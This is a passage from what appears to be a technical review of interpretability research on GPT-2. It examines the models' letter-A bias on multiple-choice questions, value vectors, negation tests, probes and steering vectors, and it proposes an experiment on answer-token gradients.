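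Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, addressed the objection with statistical baselines. They gave eight models a noun along with 16 others and asked for the two most closely related to it. Over 313 such trials, each noun appeared with every other noun in a vocabulary of 5,000. Two nouns counted as similar if the models chose similar words for them. The researchers compared these similarities with those between the nouns' hidden states, taken from separate prompts and from ordinary sentences, so the agreement can't come from the model preparing its answer at the position they measured.

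The choices predicted hidden-state similarities for words left out of the fitting better than three baselines alone could. Two baselines came from the older language models FastText and BERT, and the third was the average similarity in the other seven models. The choices therefore carried information beyond general similarities between words. They also matched the hidden states much better than free associations, for which the models named five related words of their own. But none of the baselines used the tested model's own unembedding vectors, so similarities specific to its vocabulary could still explain part of the result. The study also compares patterns of similarity and does not identify a direction for any concept.

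Two further controls would test the weekday result directly. One would measure the distances between the seven unembedding vectors and check whether the hidden states still predict the output distances after controlling for the unembedding distances. The other would define a new calendar in the prompt, such as one in which Thursday follows Monday. If the agreement comes from the vocabulary, the leftover probability should stay on the usual neighbouring days, but if the model represents the order it is using, that probability should move to the new neighbours.

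## Evidence from GPT-2 and the experiment still missing

Researchers often study the hidden states of GPT-2, a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest version because researchers can run causal experiments on all of its layers. But GPT-2 is very bad at answering multiple-choice questions by letter, so those answers are weak evidence about its concepts.

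### Why GPT-2 is a hard case

The four versions of GPT-2, Small, Medium, Large and XL, have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. XL is about a fifth of the size of the smallest models in the re-encoding experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue web text and did not tune it to follow instructions, so its training did not specifically reward replying to "Answer:" with a letter.

GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so the input embedding of the token "A" is also its unembedding vector. At the last layer, the answer-token gradient is therefore the difference between the two letters' input embeddings, apart from the final normalisation. This makes some comparisons less independent than they look. For example, if a gradient for the word "white" resembles the hidden states of texts that contain "white", the shared vector may explain part of the resemblance.

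### How GPT-2 answers lettered questions

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* tested symbol binding by presenting each question's four options in all 24 orders. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. A model that always chooses the same answer scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. On 100 science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset, GPT-2 XL scored close to the paper's random baseline of 25%.

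GPT-2's score of 25% is the lowest possible, because the most frequent of four answers must make up at least a quarter of the choices. A model that always chooses "A" scores exactly 25%, since each answer has that letter in 6 of the 24 orders. Independent random choices would score about 35% on average. The result therefore suggests that GPT-2 favours a letter or position rather than answering at random.

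*Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) measured this preference on questions whose correct answer was never A. The table shows how often each model chose "A". The last column gives the rate for random guessing.

| Task | Small | Medium | Large | XL | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name (2 options) | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% | 50% |
| Logical deduction (3) | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% | 33% |
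| Choosing a later year (4) | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science (4) | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 20% |

GPT-2 Medium and Large chose "A" almost regardless of the question, while Small and XL varied more. "A" always labelled the first option, so the figures don't show whether the models favoured the letter or the position.

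Li and Gao traced part of the bias toward "A" to the feed-forward blocks, which process each token position separately. Each block outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called value vectors, with weights that depend on the input. In GPT-2 Small, one of the value vectors behind the bias also strongly promotes "The", "This" and "There". In GPT-2 Medium, one promotes "an", "another" and "something". The models may therefore favor "A" partly as the first word of an ordinary sentence rather than as an option label. An answer-token gradient for "A" against "B" could also pick up this tendency, which is unrelated to any of the options.

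In the last one or two layers, the feed-forward blocks favoured the correct letter over "A". This is weak evidence that they had identified the answer, because anything that pushed "A" down could have the same effect. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that the last layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 often push down the top-ranked token (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*).

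The same problem affects the repairs that Li and Gao tried. Editing the value vectors and changing the attention weights both improved accuracy. But in the task with two names, the right answer was always B, so any change that suppressed "A" enough would have made the model answer correctly.

### What a null result can show

If answer-token gradients in GPT-2 show no trace of a concept, the model may not represent the concept, or it may be unable to use the multiple-choice format. If the model doesn't link answers to letters, its letter scores will not depend on the concept, however well the model represents it. The toy model without symbol binding gave this result, with the same gradient for every label mapping.

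The strength of a null result depends on how likely it would be if the concept were present. To use invented numbers, a test on a model that binds symbols might find nothing 10% of the time when the concept is present and 95% of the time when it is absent. A null result is then 9.5 times as likely if the concept is absent, which is useful evidence. In a model that doesn't bind symbols, the test might find nothing 95% of the time in both cases, so a null result should not change anyone's opinion about the concept.

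A researcher who looked only at the answer letters would miss abilities that the GPT-2 models have. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 does well in plain text at completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and that it can also complete a date range with a later year. Li and Gao report that the models fail both tasks once the answers appear as lettered options. That description fits Medium and Large better than Small, which chose "A" in 45.5% of the name questions and so was close to guessing.

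The problem extends beyond option labels. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar with more and less demanding methods. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, which by today's standards include GPT-2.

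Scoring the answers' wording removes the need for symbol binding, but a null result from raw answer probabilities can be as misleading as one from letters. Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on OpenBookQA. When they ranked answers by raw probability, the 2.7-billion-parameter version got 17.2% of the questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Correcting for how common each answer is raised this to 42.8%. They report that the correction also gave consistent gains for every GPT-2 model.

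### Where GPT-2's outputs overlap with meaning

In GPT-2, the effect of internal vectors on the output has some connection to meaning. Geva and colleagues multiplied value vectors by the output embeddings to find which tokens each vector promotes. They sampled 10 vectors from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and graduate students looked for patterns among each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. One vector, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

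Between 20% and 65% of a single value vector's top tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, depending on the layer. The overall share was 37%, compared with 16% for random vectors. Counting only concepts that the annotators classed as semantic, the shares were 24.9% and 4%. Concepts were much harder to see in the complete output of a feed-forward block, where only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted one after the researchers excluded common function words and punctuation.

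As with the weekdays, similarities between words may account for some of this, because a step along one token's embedding also raises the logits of tokens with similar embeddings. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 with the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907". After passing through the model's much smaller hidden state, the training gradient for "1907" also favoured nearby years. The gradient for "Wayne" favoured spelling variants and fragments of the name almost as strongly as the name itself.

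A value vector close to the embedding of "coffee" would thus also promote "tea", even if its only role were to make "coffee" more likely. Geva and colleagues' random vectors don't control for this, because they matched only the mean and spread of the real vectors' values. A stricter control would list the top tokens for the embeddings of randomly chosen words.

Geva and colleagues also changed what the model wrote by fixing the weights of 10 value vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" at a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Banning a list of words lowered toxicity less, to 46.9%. The intervention shows that vectors chosen by the tokens they promote can influence a property of whole texts. It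 doesn't establish that these vectors represent safety, because continuations with more polite words will also tend to be less toxic.

### Negation and analogies

Al Mofael and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Small responds to negation, using 12,000 pairs of sentences in eight templates. They compared the log-probability of the same target word after an affirmative opening and after its negation:

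score = log P(target | affirmative) − log P(target | negated)

A positive score counts as a failure. By this definition, the failure rate ranged from 24.57% for sentences about driving vehicles to 100% for sentences about capitals and about what people like.

The name "failure" is misleading, because a positive score means only that the target became less likely after the negation. The target "France", for example, should be less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of". The mean score for capitals was 2.04, so the negation typically made the target about eight times less likely. On targets like "France", a perfect model would have a 100% failure rate. The rates show that the effect of negation on the output depends heavily on the template, but we can't use them to estimate how often GPT-2 misunderstands negation.

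The causal experiments have a related problem. The researchers identified attention heads in layers 4 to 6 that affect the score, then copied the heads' outputs from the affirmative run into the negated one. The score rose, which they interpret as a shift towards the affirmative meaning. But if the copied outputs had made the negated run more like the affirmative one, the two probabilities should have moved closer together, and the average score, which was positive, should have fallen. The heads affect the target's probability, but it isn't clear that they represent negation.

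Comparing a probe with the output seems more favourable to GPT-2. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 Medium analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", where the answer is "peso". The model's most probable next token was right in 26.7% of cases. Applying the output embeddings to the hidden states in the second half of the network recovered the answer in 30.0% of cases, and a trained probe recovered it in 69.2%.

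The probe's results don't establish that GPT-2 often represents the answer without producing it, because the researchers trained the probe on the same word pairs, written in a different template. The probe could have learned that "Mexico" goes with "peso" and then needed only to detect "Mexico" in the hidden state. The researchers' control with shuffled hidden states doesn't exclude this, because shuffling also destroys the information about "Mexico". They acknowledge that they couldn't measure how well the change of template prevents such effects. It would be better to test the probe on word pairs that weren't in its training data.

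### Exploratory results from plain text

Two informal studies posted on online forums did not use answer options. In 2026, an independent researcher ran 20 prompts of the form "Socialism is" or "Cloning is" through GPT-2, five in each of four groups, to test whether the model represents politically controversial topics differently from topics that are controversial but not political. The hidden states at the last token were all very similar until the researcher subtracted their average. In the last layer, the remaining differences seemed mainly to separate abstract or social topics from concrete, physical ones, not more controversial topics from less controversial ones. The most probable next tokens showed no such grouping.

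This is expected if the most probable tokens reveal only part of what a hidden state contains. But with five prompts per group and no test on new prompts, the grouping may not be reliable, and it could reflect the topic words themselves. The grouping could also be faintly visible in the full output distribution even if the top tokens don't show it, because almost any difference between final states changes some of the 50,257 logits.

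The other study steered GPT-2 XL with vectors made from short pieces of plain text. In the simplest version, the researchers ran the model on the word "wedding", saved the hidden states before layer 6, and added them to the hidden states for another prompt. The method worked better when they also subtracted the hidden states for a contrasting text. For example, they subtracted the states for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". With this vector added, the model continued "I went up to my friend and said" with sentences about weddings. A wedding vector also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings, without making it worse on unrelated ones.

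These results suggest that researchers can find useful directions in GPT-2 without using option labels. But they are exploratory, because the researchers selected the published examples from several attempts and failed to find a vector that made the model write in French. The steered text also sometimes repeated the phrase "talk about weddings", so the vector may have encoded particular words as well as the topic.

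### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a re-encoding test of answer-token gradients in GPT-2. Existing studies show that the model is strongly biased towards "A" and that some of its internal vectors relate to meaning, but not whether its answer-token gradients contain any information about the concept in the question.

Such a test should begin by checking whether the model can answer questions in this format. For each question, the researcher should swap which answer each letter stands for, and separately vary the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" is right under one of the two mappings, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The share of questions a model answers correctly under both mappings is more informative: 0% for the model that always answers "A", 25% for independent guesses and 100% for a model that binds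 letters to answers perfectly. The researcher should also compare the log-odds under the two mappings, because a strong letter bias can hide weak binding.

GPT-2 will probably fail this check on ordinary questions. It would have the best chance with very easy questions, such as the white-object example, and with worked examples in the prompt, which consistently improved symbol binding across the models in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. The researcher should run the same procedure on a small model that can do the task. Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters is a good candidate, because it answered every colour-copying question correctly in the MIB benchmark. If the method fails there too, GPT-2's size alone doesn't explain the failure.

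Next, the researcher would compute the gradient of the difference between the two labels' logits at every layer. The prompts should cover several concepts, such as colour, size and sentiment. They should also use several label sets, such as A/B, X/Y and 1/2, because "A" is also an English article. Five concepts with 100 questions each, two mappings, two orders and three label sets would give 6,000 prompts. The experiment would take little compute, because one backward pass per prompt gives the gradients at all layers and token positions.

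We can then compare the gradients for different concepts. If the colour and sentiment gradients are as similar as the gradients from two random halves of the colour questions, they contain little that is specific to either concept. This comparison is uninformative at the last layer, where the gradient is nearly the same for every question by construction.

The researcher would also average the gradients over the two mappings, once with the sign correction to estimate the direction for the answer and once without it to estimate the direction for the letter. Noise alone would give the corrected average some length, so the researcher should compare that length with the lengths of averages that use randomly assigned signs.

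To test whether the corrected average relates to the concept, the researcher needs a direction that doesn't come from a question. For colour, this could be the difference between the mean hidden states for texts about white things and texts about grey things. Because GPT-2 shares its input and output embeddings, the texts should imply the colours without naming them, for example by mentioning fresh snow or storm clouds.

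Finally, the researcher would add each direction to the hidden states and measure its effect under both label mappings and in free continuations. Random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the output. Judges who don't know which vector was used should rate the continuations. A separate count should exclude continuations that contain "white" or "grey", because a vector that only makes those words more likely could otherwise be mistaken for one that represents the concept.

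The table gives possible outcomes for one concept at one layer before the last. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. The "Cosine" column gives the cosine between the corrected gradient and the plain-text direction, and the next two columns show whether each direction changes free text as intended.

| Right under both mappings | Cosine | Gradient changes free text | Plain-text direction changes free text | Reading |
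|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01 | No | Yes | A direction from plain text influences the topic, but the lettered questions don't reveal it |
| 3% | 0.01 | No | No | No conclusion about the concept |
| 3% | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | The model may bind weakly, with a letter bias that hides this in its answers |
| 92% | 0.02 | No | Yes | The model binds letters, but the gradient at this layer mainly controls the answer |
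| 92% | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | The gradient partly recovers a direction related to the concept |
| 92% | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | The gradient may have found another direction for the concept, or a side effect on the text |

Given the existing evidence, the first row is the most likely result for GPT-2. The third would be the most surprising, and comparing the log-odds under the two mappings would help to check it. If binding is weak but real, swapping the letters should shift the log-odds toward the correct answer, even when the model chooses "A" both times.
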